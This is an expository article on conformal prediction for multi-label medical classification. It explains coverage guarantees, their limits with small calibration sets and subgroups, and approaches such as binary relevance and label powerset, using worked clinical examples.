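# Conformal prediction for multi-label classification and its use in clinical decision support

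## Multi-label classification and conformal prediction: the basics

Conformal prediction is a method that turns a classifier's output into a set of possible answers. The user chooses how often the set may miss the true answer, say one time in ten, and the method makes the sets large enough to keep misses at or below that rate. It works with any classifier, accurate or not. The guarantee depends on the assumption that past and future cases are exchangeable, which means roughly that their order carries no information.

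Multi-label classification is the task of predicting every label that applies to a case when several can apply at once. Tyagi and Guo (2024), in *Multi-label Classification under Uncertainty*, give the example of a patient who has both diabetes and prostate cancer. A program that must pick one diagnosis will miss at least one of these diseases. Single-label classification avoids this problem by assuming that each case has exactly one correct label. Conformal prediction was developed on single-label problems and is easiest to learn there.

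### Two kinds of set

The true label set for the man above is {diabetes, prostate cancer}. He has both diseases, and his doctors need to treat both.

A prediction set looks like the set of labels assigned in multi-label classification, but its members are candidates that the method could not rule out at a chosen confidence level. *Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning* (Gammerman and Vovk, 2008) gives the example of a real patient with acute abdominal pain and nine possible diagnoses. At 95% confidence, the set was {cholecystitis, dyspepsia}, an inflamed gallbladder or indigestion. This did not mean that the patient had both, and the recorded diagnosis was dyspepsia. The set grew with the confidence level, from dyspepsia alone at 90% to five diagnoses, including appendicitis, at 99%.

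That reading works because the records allow only one diagnosis per patient. *Machine Learning* (Gammerman, 2025), a 1996 lecture reissued with new notes, describes one such data set from Scotland, with 6,387 patients, 135 symptoms and nine mutually exclusive diseases. A data set like this can't correctly record a patient who has both an inflamed gallbladder and indigestion.

In multi-label conformal prediction, each candidate in the prediction set can itself be a set of labels. For the man with diabetes and cancer, a conformal predictor might output two combinations, {diabetes} and {diabetes, prostate cancer}. Both contain diabetes, so only the cancer is uncertain. Label powerset produces this form of output because it treats each combination of labels as one class, and ten conditions already make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Binary relevance treats each label as a separate yes-or-no problem,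 so its output here would be "yes" for diabetes and "yes or no" for cancer. Tyagi and Guo object that binary relevance ignores dependencies between labels and that label powerset becomes too slow when there are many labels. The later section on guarantees for a whole set of labels covers what it should mean for such an output to contain the truth.

### Why a classifier's probability is not an error rate

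Most classifiers attach a number between 0 and 1 to each label. A score of 0.9 means "wrong one time in ten" only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that among all the cases to which the classifier gives 90%, the label applies to 90%. Training does not ensure this. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, treat the outputs of a neural network as a heuristic because the network may have overfitted its training data and its numbers come with no guarantee.

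Calibrated predictions are also not necessarily useful. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Random Forest Calibration*, imagine a forecaster who gives the home team a 60% chance of winning every match, whoever is playing. If home teams do win 60% of the time, the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts are nearly useless because they don't distinguish one match from another.

Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026) show in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* that models that rank patients about equally well can give the same patient very different probabilities. They fitted five types of model to the same six facts about 6,087 people with a suspected blood clot in the leg. The chance that a model ranked a random patient with a clot above a random patient without one was between 0.81 and 0.84. Yet one person got a probability of 36% from logistic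 regression, 37% from a neural network and 3% from a random forest. Another person's five probabilities ranged from 0 to 10%, on both sides of the 2% threshold the researchers used to classify patients as having a clot. Poor calibration explained only part of the spread. Two calibrated models can still disagree about a patient, because calibration concerns averages over groups and the models group patients differently.

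The problem appears in multi-label work too. In *Pathogen prevalence, feature composition and cross-centre generalisability of machine learning diagnostic models*, the predictions for 18 respiratory pathogens had a mean calibration slope of 0.41. The ideal is 1, and a lower value means that the probabilities are too extreme. Their average squared error was 0.0838, compared with 0.0847 for always predicting each pathogen's overall frequency. Which model appears better calibrated can also depend on the metric. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a test on blistering diseases of the mouth, Claude did better than Gemini on squared error but much worse on the average gap between stated confidence and observed frequency (0.251 against 0.083).

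Conformal prediction uses these numbers uncorrected, and only to identify labels that look unusual. It gets the error rate from held-out cases whose correct labels are known.

### Split conformal prediction by hand

Conformal prediction needs a nonconformity score, which measures how poorly a case and a proposed label fit the other data. A simple choice is one minus the classifier's probability for the label. If the classifier gives appendicitis a probability of 0.85, the score for appendicitis is 0.15.

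Conformal prediction also needs a calibration set, which consists of labelled cases that the developer keeps out of training and uses to set a threshold. "Calibration" in this sense has little to do with calibrated probabilities. Training cases are unsuitable because the classifier was fitted to their labels, so its scores on them would look too good.

The last requirement is exchangeability. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates define it in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) as the condition that every reordering of the cases has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from one population satisfy it. So do records drawn at random without replacement from a finite archive, although those draws are not independent. The condition probably fails when a hospital calibrates on summer patients and then applies the method to flu patients in winter.

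Suppose now that a classifier chooses between appendicitis, cholecystitis and dyspepsia, that each patient has exactly one of them, and that 19 patients with known diagnoses form the calibration set. The user accepts an error level α of 0.1, which is a confidence level of 90%. For each of the 19, take one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true diagnosis, and sort the results. With invented numbers:

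0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.21, 0.25, 0.28, 0.32, 0.37, 0.42, 0.48, 0.55, **0.60**, 0.81

The threshold is the k-th smallest score, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up. Here n + 1 is 20, for the 19 old patients and the new one, so k = ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18 and the threshold is 0.60. Under exchangeability, the score of the new patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20, and the 18 lowest ranks put it at or below the threshold (the next section gives the proof and its limits).

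For a new patient, the prediction set includes every diagnosis with a score of at most 0.60, which means a probability of at least 0.40.

| Patient | Appendicitis | Cholecystitis | Dyspepsia | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | {appendicitis} |
| B | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.43 | {cholecystitis, dyspepsia} |
| C | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.27 | { } |

Patient A gets a single label because the other two diagnoses fit badly enough for the method to rule them out at this error level. A single label is the most useful output for a doctor, though it can still be wrong.

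Patient B's prediction set contains two diagnoses, gallbladder disease and indigestion. One of them is probably right, but the data are not enough to tell which. A doctor would want a test to distinguish them and has no reason to treat both.

Patient C gets the empty set, which is certainly wrong, since everyone in the example has one of the three diseases. Gammerman and Vovk read an empty set as a warning that the case is unusual. Here, only one of the 19 calibration patients had a true diagnosis with a probability as low as that of patient C's best candidate. An empty *prediction set* means only that no candidate passed the threshold. Reading it as "healthy" would be a bad mistake, because that confuses it with an empty *true label set*, which means that none of the listed conditions applies. Lowering α to 0.05 moves the threshold to the 19th score, 0.81, and patient C's set then goes from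 no diagnoses to all three. Some scores avoid empty sets. Angelopoulos and Bates describe one that adds labels in order of probability until their running total reaches a threshold, with a small change so that at least one label is always included.

Much of the multi-label literature expresses the same calculation using p-values. A label's conformal p-value is the share of cases, including the new one, whose score is at least as high as the new case's score for that label. Patient B's score for dyspepsia is 0.57. Two of the 19 calibration scores are at least that high, so counting the patient's own score, the p-value is 3/20, or 0.15. The prediction set includes every label whose p-value exceeds α, so it includes dyspepsia. In the real abdominal case above, dyspepsia had a p-value of 80.56%, cholecystitis 5.72% and every other label less than 3%, so the set at 95% confidence contained only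 dyspepsia and cholecystitis. These p-values are not probabilities of disease and need not add up to 100%.

Coverage is how often the prediction set contains the truth. The 90% is marginal coverage, an average over all patients and all possible calibration sets, so it describes the procedure and not the chance that patient A has appendicitis. In *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, Shafer and Vovk (2007) explain this with bets. Before seeing any data, one could safely offer odds of 19 to 1 that a 95% set will contain the truth, but one would want to withdraw the offer after seeing that the set is empty.

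The guarantee holds even with a poor classifier, but the prediction sets become less efficient, meaning larger and therefore less informative. In a simulation on artificial data, Gammerman and Vovk gave a Bayesian method and a conformal method the same badly wrong assumption about how the data arose. The Bayesian method's 90% intervals contained only about 15% of the true values. The conformal intervals still contained the true values at the stated rate, but they became much wider. Wide intervals are better than intervals that miss far more often than stated, but a doctor learns nothing if every patient gets the set {appendicitis, cholecystitis, dyspepsia}.

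### Where the method came from

Conformal prediction took shape at Royal Holloway, University of London, in the mid-1990s. Its founding paper, *Learning by Transduction* (Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik, 1998), builds on the support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary between two classes depends on a few critical examples called support vectors. The researchers gave a new case each label in turn, fitted the machine each time, and measured their confidence in a prediction by how few support vectors there were under the rejected label. In their first test, telling handwritten 2s from 7s, the new algorithm made 5 errors in 100 and the standard machine made 1, so they kept the standard machine's predictions and attached the new confidence measure to them.

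Gammerman traces conformal predictors to these discussions and to further papers with Craig Saunders in 1999. The original form refits the classifier for every candidate label of every new case, which is slow. Angelopoulos and colleagues credit the split version, which trains the classifier once, to 2002 work by Harris Papadopoulos and co-workers. Vovk, Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out the full theory in their 2005 book, *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*.

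### How a random forest classifies

Many of the medical studies take their scores from a random forest, a classifier that *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) introduced. A random forest combines many decision trees. Each tree puts a case through a series of questions (is the blood test positive? is the patient over 60?) until it reaches an end point, or leaf, that assigns a label. To make the trees differ, the algorithm trains each one on its own random sample of the training cases, drawn with replacement, which leaves out about a third of them. It also chooses each question from only a small random subset of the inputs. The forest then predicts the label that gets the most votes from the trees. A forest can be much more accurate than a single tree. On a breast cancer data set of 699 cases, individual trees had an error rate of 6.3%, compared with 2.9% for the forest.

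Users commonly read a random forest's vote share as a probability, so 400 votes from 500 trees become 80%. Voting gives little support for that reading because, as *Making Sense of Random Forest Probabilities* (2018) points out, 251 correct votes out of 500 are enough to classify a case correctly. In the paper's simulated example, a forest has the lowest achievable error rate but terrible probabilities. Forests have done better in practice than this suggests. Shaker and Hüllermeier compared them with a range of correction methods and found that a well-tuned forest did as well as the leading methods, or better. The forest in the blood-clot study overestimated risk, but Yusufujiang and colleagues had tuned it for ranking patients and left most of its settings at their defaults, so its failure may reflect that tuning more than forests in general. A conformal predictor can use one minus the vote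 share as its score whether or not the shares are good probabilities, but bad shares lead to larger prediction sets.

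## What the coverage theorem proves and what it leaves out

The 90% coverage in the example with 19 calibration patients comes from a short theorem about ranks. The theorem applies when each case has one true label, and it holds for a calibration set of any size and a classifier of any quality. But the rate is only an average over patients and calibration sets, so a hospital that calibrates once can end up below it, and coverage can be much lower for some groups of patients than for others.

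### The theorem and its proof

Take n calibration cases and one new case, and assume that all n + 1 are exchangeable. The developer fixes a score function before looking at any of them, usually by training a classifier on other data. As before, the threshold q is the k-th smallest calibration score, with k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, and the prediction set C contains every label that scores at most q. Then

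1 − α ≤ P(the true label is in C) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

The lower bound needs nothing further. The upper bound also requires that no two scores are equal.

Angelopoulos and Bates give the standard proof. Suppose first that no scores tie. The true label is in C exactly when its score is at most q, meaning that the score is among the k lowest of all n + 1. Because the cases are exchangeable and the same function scores them all, the new case's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. The probability that C contains the true label is therefore k/(n + 1). Since k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, this probability is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n + 1). C also includes labels whose scores equal q, so ties can only raise the coverage.

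At α = 0.1, coverage is exactly 90% with the 19 patients from the earlier example, and 10/11, or 90.9%, with 10 patients. With 8 patients, k is 9, but there are only eight scores. The threshold then becomes infinite and every patient's prediction set includes every diagnosis, so coverage is 100% but the sets provide no information.

The theorem requires the score function to be fixed before the calibration cases are used. If a developer tries five score functions on the calibration cases and keeps the one with the smallest prediction sets, the chosen function depends on the calibration cases but not on the new case. The scores of the calibration cases and the new case are then no longer exchangeable, so the second step of the proof fails.

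### Full, split, smoothed and online versions

The theorem above is for split conformal prediction. The original form, called full or transductive, has no separate calibration set. For each candidate label, it scores every case, old and new, against the others. The rank argument still works if the result of training does not depend on the order of the cases.

Shafer and Vovk work through the full version with 25 iris flowers. They know the species of 24 and want to classify the last one, which has the longest sepal in the sample, from sepal length alone. It is in fact a versicolor. They tried three nonconformity scores:

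| Score based on | p-value for setosa | p-value for versicolor | Set at 95% | Set at 92% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.08 | 0.32 | {setosa, versicolor} | {versicolor} |
| Distance from the species average | 0.04 | 0.08 | {versicolor} | { } |
| Support vector machine | 0.08 | 1 | {setosa, versicolor} | {versicolor} |

All three scores have the same guarantee, but they produce different sets for the same flower. The species average does best at 95% and worst at 92%, so one flower isn't enough to choose among them.

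Splitting the data saves computing time, but each case is then used either to train the classifier or to set the threshold, not both, as Vovk (2012) points out in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*. He therefore expects full conformal prediction to give smaller sets. Cross-conformal prediction is a compromise that fits a handful of models and uses every case for both purposes.

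Ordinary conformal p-values are slightly too cautious because they count tied scores in full, and the new case always ties with itself. A smoothed p-value counts ties only in part:

p = (number of scores above the new case's + τ × number equal to it) / (n + 1),

where τ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. Patient B's score for dyspepsia was 0.57, and two of the 19 calibration scores were higher, so the smoothed p-value is (2 + τ)/20, somewhere between 0.10 and 0.15. Suppose that the user sets α to 0.12. The ordinary method always includes dyspepsia for this patient, and over all patients it covers 90% where the user asked for 88%. The smoothed method includes dyspepsia only if τ is above 0.4, and its coverage is exactly 88%. But then patient B's list of diagnoses depends partly on a random number, and running the program again could change it. Doctors would probably not accept that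 for the sake of two percentage points, and most users of the split method leave the randomisation out.

Smoothing matters more in theory, because it gives the online version its strongest property. In online prediction, the true label of each case becomes known after the prediction, and the case joins the data for the next one. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) restates the main result, which is that a smoothed predictor is exactly valid, meaning that it makes an error with probability α at each trial, independently of the other trials. This independence is surprising because each prediction reuses all the earlier data, but it again follows from ranks. Whether the tenth score is the highest of the ten, for example, doesn't affect how the first nine rank among themselves. By the law of large numbers, the share of errors then approaches α over a long run.

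A hospital that calibrates once and then predicts for thousands of patients uses the same threshold for all of them, so if the threshold is too low for one patient it is too low for the next. Gammerman and Vovk prove that the error rate will be close to α in the online setting, but for the ordinary "batch" setting, which is the hospital's, they describe this closeness only as an empirical fact. To work online, the hospital would need a confirmed diagnosis after each prediction, which often arrives late or never. Gammerman and Vovk also studied settings between online and batch, and found that the online guarantee largely holds there.

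### Why a bad classifier is still valid

The proof does not depend on the classifier's accuracy. Angelopoulos and Bates consider the extreme case in which the scores are random noise. The prediction set is then a random selection of labels, large enough to include the true one at the required rate. At 90% confidence, each label has a 90% chance of being in the set, whatever the patient's symptoms. The average set contains 2.7 labels if there are three possible diagnoses and 8.1 if there are nine.

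A good classifier gives true labels low scores, which lowers the threshold, so few wrong labels fall below it. The classifier therefore determines how useful the sets are, and Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision when using the method.

Shafer and Vovk's practical strategy is therefore to secure validity under a weak assumption, then use stronger assumptions to make the sets small. Sometimes the weak assumption alone gives a set just as small. In 1900, students of the mathematician Emanuel Czuber drew balls from an urn and recorded a series of counts. The statistician R. A. Fisher's classical formula, which assumes a normal distribution, uses the first 19 counts to predict with 95% confidence that the next will be between 10 and 23. A conformal predictor that assumes only exchangeability gives the same range, which contains the actual next count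 of 16.

The score in the example with 19 patients, one minus the probability of the label, gives the smallest sets on average, but Angelopoulos and Bates warn that it tends to cover hard groups too rarely and easy groups too often.

### Coverage after a single calibration

The probability in the theorem is taken over two random draws, the calibration set and the new patient. A hospital draws its calibration set once and then uses the resulting threshold for later patients.

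Coverage varies from one calibration set to another, and its exact distribution can be derived if the scores have no ties and the cases are independent draws from one population, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability. Let F(t) be the share of the population whose true label has a score of at most t. Once the calibration set has fixed the threshold q, the coverage for future patients is F(q). Applying F to the true-label score of a random case gives a number that is uniform between 0 and 1, so F(q) is the k-th smallest of n independent uniform numbers. It therefore follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. Its mean is k/(n + 1), as in the theorem, and its spread depends on n.

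With 10 calibration cases and a 90% target, k is 10, so the threshold is the highest of the ten scores. Coverage falls below 85% only if all ten uniform numbers are below 0.85, which has probability 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.197.

Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, found almost the same figure with real images. They trained a classifier on 10,000 microscope images of colon tissue, each showing one of nine tissue types. They then calibrated it many times on small separate sets and measured the coverage of each calibration on other images. Average coverage was above 90%, as it should be. But with calibration sets of 10, 19% of the calibrations had coverage below 85%. The shortfall disappeared only when the sets reached 200 images. The Beta distribution gives the following values for a 90% target:

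| Calibration cases | Average coverage | Chance that coverage is below 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.9% | 19.7% |
| 19 | 90.0% | 19.8% |
| 50 | 90.2% | 11.2% |
| 200 | 90.0% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 90.0% | less than 0.01% |

Calibrating on 19 patients, as in the earlier example, is no safer than calibrating on 10, because the threshold set with 10 has a higher average coverage. With 200 patients, the risk of low coverage is small but not zero.

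Kladny and colleagues argue that the usual guarantee presumes a fresh calibration set before each round of use, which they consider infeasible in clinics. They recommend a bound that Vovk proved for a single calibration set. For a chosen risk δ, coverage is at least 1 − E with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

P(Binomial(n, E) ≤ ⌊α(n + 1) − 1⌋) ≤ δ.

Here, Binomial(n, E) is the number of successes in n trials that each succeed with probability E. For a 90% target and δ = 0.05, the bound guarantees coverage of only 74% with 10 calibration cases, about 86% with 200 and about 88% with 1,000. A simpler but cruder form replaces E with α + √(−ln δ / 2n). A developer who wants 90% coverage with this extra assurance can use the cruder formula to choose a smaller error level. With 1,000 cases and the same δ, that means setting the coverage target to about 94%. With 150 or fewer cases, the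 method returns the full list of labels.

Kladny and colleagues conclude that the bound is informative only for very large calibration sets. This is a fair complaint for rare diseases but less serious for common conditions, for which hospital archives ordinarily hold 1,000 labelled cases. Angelopoulos and Bates had already recommended about that many because coverage then usually lies between 88% and 92%. The Kladny paper is valuable mainly as a warning to medical users, who may read "valid for any sample size" as permission to calibrate on a few dozen patients. If a hospital's threshold gives low coverage by chance, the hospital can't detect this from its calibration data. It would need more labelled patients, and if it had them, it could use them for calibration.

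### No guarantee for the individual patient

Coverage is also averaged over patients, and a large calibration set doesn't change that. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor who uses 95% intervals to tell patients how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The intervals could be wrong for every patient under 25 and still reach 95% coverage overall, as long as they are right often enough for older patients.

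A patient would like conditional coverage, meaning a 95% chance of being right for people with exactly their age, history and symptoms. In symbols, P(true label is in C | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for almost every possible patient description x. No useful method can promise this for every possible population. Building on work by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, Vovk proved that a classifier with this guarantee must include each label with probability at least 1 − α, for almost every x that has probability zero of recurring exactly. Nearly every patient is such a case when age is recorded in days and blood values to several decimals.

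The proof relies on a change to the population that is too small to show up in the data. Suppose a method leaves out dyspepsia too often for patients near some description x. We can choose a group of patients around x so small that the data will almost certainly include none of them. We can then construct a second population that is identical except that everyone in this group has dyspepsia. The data look the same in both populations, so the method still leaves out dyspepsia for the group, and in the second population it is wrong too often. To avoid being wrong too often in any population, a method must include dyspepsia nearly always, and the same is true of every other diagnosis.

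The average prediction set must therefore contain at least a share 1 − α of all the labels. With nine diagnoses and 90% confidence, that means at least 8.1 diagnoses on average, which a classifier that outputs random noise can also achieve. When the outcome is a number, the prediction interval must be infinitely long with high probability. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) still lists this result among the fundamental limits of the field. The limit can be avoided when patient descriptions recur. For example, if the inputs are three yes-or-no questions, there are only eight kinds of patient, and a developer with enough data can calibrate for each kind separately.

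A more modest goal is 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population. Running ordinary conformal prediction at 99.5% achieves this, because misses then affect at most 0.5% of all patients. Even if all the misses fall in one subgroup containing 10% of patients, that subgroup's miss rate is at most 5%. But intervals at 99.5% can be very wide, and Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do much better. The goal is this hard to meet because it covers every possible subgroup, including ones no one would think to name. If the developer lists the relevant groups in advance, such as age bands, each can have its own threshold and guarantee, but each also needs its own calibration patients.

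The 90% attached to a conformal prediction set is a rate for the population. It is easy to mistake this for a personal measure, because the predictor uses the patient's own data and two patients can get very different sets. A commentary in *Nature Medicine* called for AI systems to report their uncertainty so that they give reliable advice to all individual patients, and described conformal prediction as a tool "that can produce personalized measures of uncertainty". Jessica Hullman (2024), in *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, objects that relaxed forms of conditional coverage exist but truly personalised uncertainty does not.

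Hullman lists three other misreadings. The nonconformity score only compares a patient and a proposed label with what the model has learned, but some papers describe it as an absolute measure of how strange a patient is, as if it protected against distribution shift. Other papers acknowledge the problem of shift but overlook that the newer methods for handling it all require some knowledge of the shift. A common method gives more weight to calibration patients who resemble those at the new site, which requires the user to know or estimate how the two populations differ.

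The last misreading Hullman describes is the opposite mistake. Some sceptical papers reject conformal prediction in medicine because its coverage fails in subgroups, but they consider only the simplest split method. Hullman warns against such blanket statements, since other versions do guarantee coverage for chosen groups or for each class. She is right on the mathematics, because the impossibility result rules out a guarantee for every conceivable patient but not for named groups. However, a particular hospital may not have enough data to use these versions.

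### Coverage for each disease

Class-conditional coverage is a separate guarantee for each true label: P(true label is in C | true label = y) ≥ 1 − α for every y. This is much closer to what a doctor worried about missed cancers needs than the overall coverage rate, which common and easy diagnoses can dominate.

The method compares a new patient with calibration patients who have the proposed disease and with no one else. For a label y, the p-value is

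p(y) = (1 + number of calibration patients with disease y whose score is at least the new patient's score for y) / (1 + number of calibration patients with disease y).

The prediction set again contains the labels with p-values above α. The method does not require knowing the new patient's disease, because it tests each disease against patients who had that disease. For the true disease, the new patient is exchangeable with the patients in the comparison, so the rank argument applies within that group. The user can also choose a different α for each disease, for instance 1% for cancer and 10% for indigestion.

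Vovk compared ordinary and class-conditional conformal prediction on 4,601 emails, some of them spam. He used 999 for calibration and 1,000 for testing, with a target error rate of 5%, and repeated the experiment with eight random splits. The ordinary method had an average error rate of 5.75%, but the rate was 3.64% for genuine email and 9.06% for spam. With class-conditional p-values, the rates were 5.10% for genuine email and 5.15% for spam, while the share of messages that got both labels rose slightly, from 0.41% to 1.15%.

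A rare disease may have too few calibration patients for the method ever to rule it out. The smallest possible p-value for a disease with m calibration patients is 1/(m + 1). To rule the disease out for anyone at 99% confidence, this must be at most 0.01, so m must be at least 99. With 98 patients, the smallest p-value is 1/99, just above 0.01, so the disease appears in every patient's prediction set. The minimum is 19 patients at 95% confidence and 9 at 90%.

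These are the minimums for the method to be of any use, and coverage still varies from one calibration set to the next. With exactly 99 patients, the threshold is their highest score, and the chance that true coverage is below 98% is 0.98⁹⁹, or about 14%. In those cases the program misses the disease more than twice as often as the user intended. If the disease affects one person in a thousand, a random sample would need about 99,000 people to include 99 patients. A developer can avoid needing such a large sample by collecting patients separately for each disease, since each p-value uses only one group, but they still have to be typical of the patients the system will be used on. Vovk suggests keeping the typical group at about 100 or more.

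Class-conditional coverage also does not give the probability that a particular prediction set is right, which doctors often want to know. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 people screened have cancer, and that coverage is 95% for both the healthy and the sick. Up to 5% of the 9,900 healthy people, or 495, could get the set {cancer}, while at most 100 people with that set have the disease. If all 495 did get it, most of the {cancer} results would be wrong even though the guarantee held.

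When there are hundreds of classes and many are rare, separate guarantees for each class can require very large prediction sets. *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees* (Bhattacharyya, Ding and Barber, 2026) studies a compromise that Ding had introduced with other colleagues. Macro-coverage is the average of the coverage rates of all classes, so a disease with 20 patients counts as much as one with 20,000. The method sets a single threshold but weights the calibration scores so that each class contributes equally. With K classes, the guarantee falls short of 1 − α by at most 1/(K × m), where m is the number of calibration cases in the smallest class that has any. For 20 diseases and 5 patients with the rarest, the shortfall is at most one percentage point, and the user can remove it by lowering α by the same amount.

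In a test on photographs of 330 plant species, with a coverage target of 95%, class-by-class calibration gave sets averaging 263 species, too many to be useful for identifying a plant. The macro-coverage method's sets averaged 9.2 species with the usual score and 4.4 with a score that adjusts for how common each species is. Ordinary conformal prediction gave sets of 5.9 and 3.7 species with the same two scores, but without the guarantee for the average class. On a second collection, with 857 species of plants and animals, class-by-class sets averaged 827 species, compared with 19.6 for the macro-coverage method with the adjusted score.

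The experiments included no medical data, and a high average over diseases can still hide complete failure on one disease. With 20 diseases, a system that always covers 19 of them and never covers the last has a macro-coverage of 95%. If diseases with no calibration patients carry more than a share α of the total weight, every prediction set has to contain every label. The user may reduce their weight after seeing the counts, which makes the sets usable again, but those diseases then count for less in the guarantee.

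## Guarantees for a whole set of labels

The coverage theorem applies to cases with one true label, which a prediction set either contains or misses. When a case has several true labels, an output can be partly right, for example by including a patient's diabetes but omitting their cancer. A developer therefore has to decide what counts as a correct output before calibrating.

Suppose a classifier checks chest X-rays for four findings: effusion (fluid around a lung), an enlarged heart, pneumonia and pneumothorax (air around a lung, which can make it collapse). A patient can have any number of these, including none. For one patient, the classifier gives effusion a probability of 0.92, an enlarged heart 0.70, pneumonia 0.35 and pneumothorax 0.03. With invented calibration results, four common methods give the following outputs, each with 95% confidence for the patient as a whole.

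| Method | Output for this patient | The output is correct if |
|---|---|---|
| Binary relevance | Effusion: present. Enlarged heart: present or absent. Pneumonia: present or absent. Pneumothorax: absent | no answer rules out the truth about its finding |
| Label powerset | {effusion}, {effusion, enlarged heart} or {effusion, enlarged heart, pneumonia} | one of these combinations is exactly the true label set |
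| Containment | {effusion, enlarged heart, pneumonia} | the list leaves out no true finding |
| Inner and outer sets | Surely effusion, possibly also an enlarged heart and pneumonia | every "sure" finding is true and no true finding is missing from both lists |

If the patient really has effusion and pneumonia but a normal heart, label powerset is wrong and the other three methods are right. If the patient has only an enlarged heart, containment alone is right. A reported coverage of 95% therefore means little until one knows which of these events the researchers counted. (A 2014 study of chronic fatigue took yet another route and copied each patient once per label; a later section examines it.)

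### One predictor for each finding

Binary relevance runs a separate conformal predictor for each finding, with two candidate answers, "present" and "absent". The score for "present" is one minus the finding's probability, and the score for "absent" is that probability. Each finding has its own threshold, and the output includes every answer that scores at or below it.

| Finding | Probability | Threshold at 95% | Answer | Threshold at 98.75% | Answer |
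|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion | 0.92 | 0.60 | present | 0.85 | present |
| Enlarged heart | 0.70 | 0.45 | present | 0.75 | present or absent |
| Pneumonia | 0.35 | 0.70 | present or absent | 0.90 | present or absent |
| Pneumothorax | 0.03 | 0.20 | absent | 0.55 | absent |

"Present or absent" means that the program can't settle the question, and a doctor might order another test. An output can also contain neither answer. If pneumothorax had a probability of 0.40, "present" would score 0.60 and "absent" 0.40, both above the 95% threshold of 0.20. One of the two must be true, so this output is certainly wrong, like the empty set for patient C earlier. *Conformal Rule-Based Multi-label Classification* (Hüllermeier, Fürnkranz and Loza Mencia, 2020) suggests abstaining on a label when both answers have low support. Replacing "neither" with "present or absent" does this and can only raise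 coverage.

If each finding has 95% coverage, the program misses any particular finding at most 5% of the time. With four findings, the chance of at least one miss is at most the sum of the individual chances, 20%, so all four answers are right at least 80% of the time. This union bound holds however the misses are related. The figure is 0.95⁴, or 81.5%, if the misses are independent, and 95% if they always fall on the same patients. With 14 findings, the union bound guarantees only 30%, and independent misses would give 49%.

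To guarantee 95% coverage for the patient as a whole, the developer divides the error level by the number of findings. With four findings, the error level for each is 0.05/4 = 0.0125, so each needs 98.75% coverage. As the table shows, the program then no longer gives a definite answer about the heart. The method also needs more calibration patients. The smallest possible p-value, 1/(n + 1), must be at most 1/80, so n must be at least 79. With 14 findings, the minimum is 279. For this reason, Najjar, Berthou and Vorobieva (2025), in *Scaling multi-label conformal prediction with label interactions*, consider the method unsuitable for large numbers of labels.

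If misses are independent, dividing the error level among the four findings gives a joint coverage of 0.9875⁴, or 95.1%, barely above the 95% target. Coverage exceeds the target by more if a few poor images cause most of the misses for all four findings, which seems likely with X-rays. In the extreme case, where the misses for all four findings always fall on the same images, joint coverage is 98.75%, and the program leaves more findings undecided than it needs to.

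A more serious problem is that the joint guarantee can hold while the program misses every case of a rare finding. If 1% of patients have a pneumothorax, a program that always answers "absent" has an error rate of 1%, which is within the permitted 1.25%. Class-conditional calibration prevents this by comparing "present" only with calibration patients who have the finding and "absent" only with those who don't. Hüllermeier and colleagues calibrate in this way because most labels don't apply to most cases, so the evidence for "absent" nearly always looks stronger. Their program looks for the best rule supporting each answer, then compares its quality with that of the best rules for training cases in which the same answer was correct. But at the 98.75% level, the hospital needs at least 79 calibration patients with a pneumothorax, or about 7,900 X-rays in a random sample.

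### Every combination as a candidate

With label powerset, four findings give 2⁴ = 16 candidates, counting the empty combination, and exactly one of them is the patient's true label set, so the coverage theorem applies unchanged. The developer doesn't have to divide the error level among the findings, and 19 calibration patients are enough for the method to be able to rule out candidates at 95% coverage, whether there are four findings or 14.

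The method needs a score for a whole combination of findings. One option is to add up, over all the findings, the gap between the classifier's probability and the combination's value for that finding (1 if present, 0 if absent). For {effusion, enlarged heart}, the score is 0.08 + 0.30 + 0.35 + 0.03 = 0.76. Adding pneumonia to this combination raises the score to 1.06, effusion alone scores 1.16, and {effusion, pneumonia} scores 1.46. With a threshold of 1.20, the prediction set contains the first three combinations. Binary relevance could not produce this set, because it leaves both the heart and pneumonia open and so allows all four combinations of the two, including pneumonia with a normal heart.

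Some versions of this score add a penalty for each pair of labels that never occurred together in the training data. Najjar and colleagues note that this can make the prediction sets much smaller. The overall guarantee still holds because the calibration scores include the same penalties, but a patient with a pair of diseases that never occurred together in the training data becomes more likely to be among the 5% that the method misses.

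Fourteen chest X-ray findings can form 16,384 combinations, most of which will never appear in the training data. A classifier that learns each combination as a separate class has no examples of the missing ones. One response is to leave them out. In a test on landscape photographs with six labels and 64 possible combinations, Tyagi and Guo found 14 combinations in the data and kept the eight that occurred more than 20 times. The guarantee then applies only to photographs with one of those eight combinations. A hospital that did the same would exclude patients with unusual combinations of diseases, who may need the most help with diagnosis.

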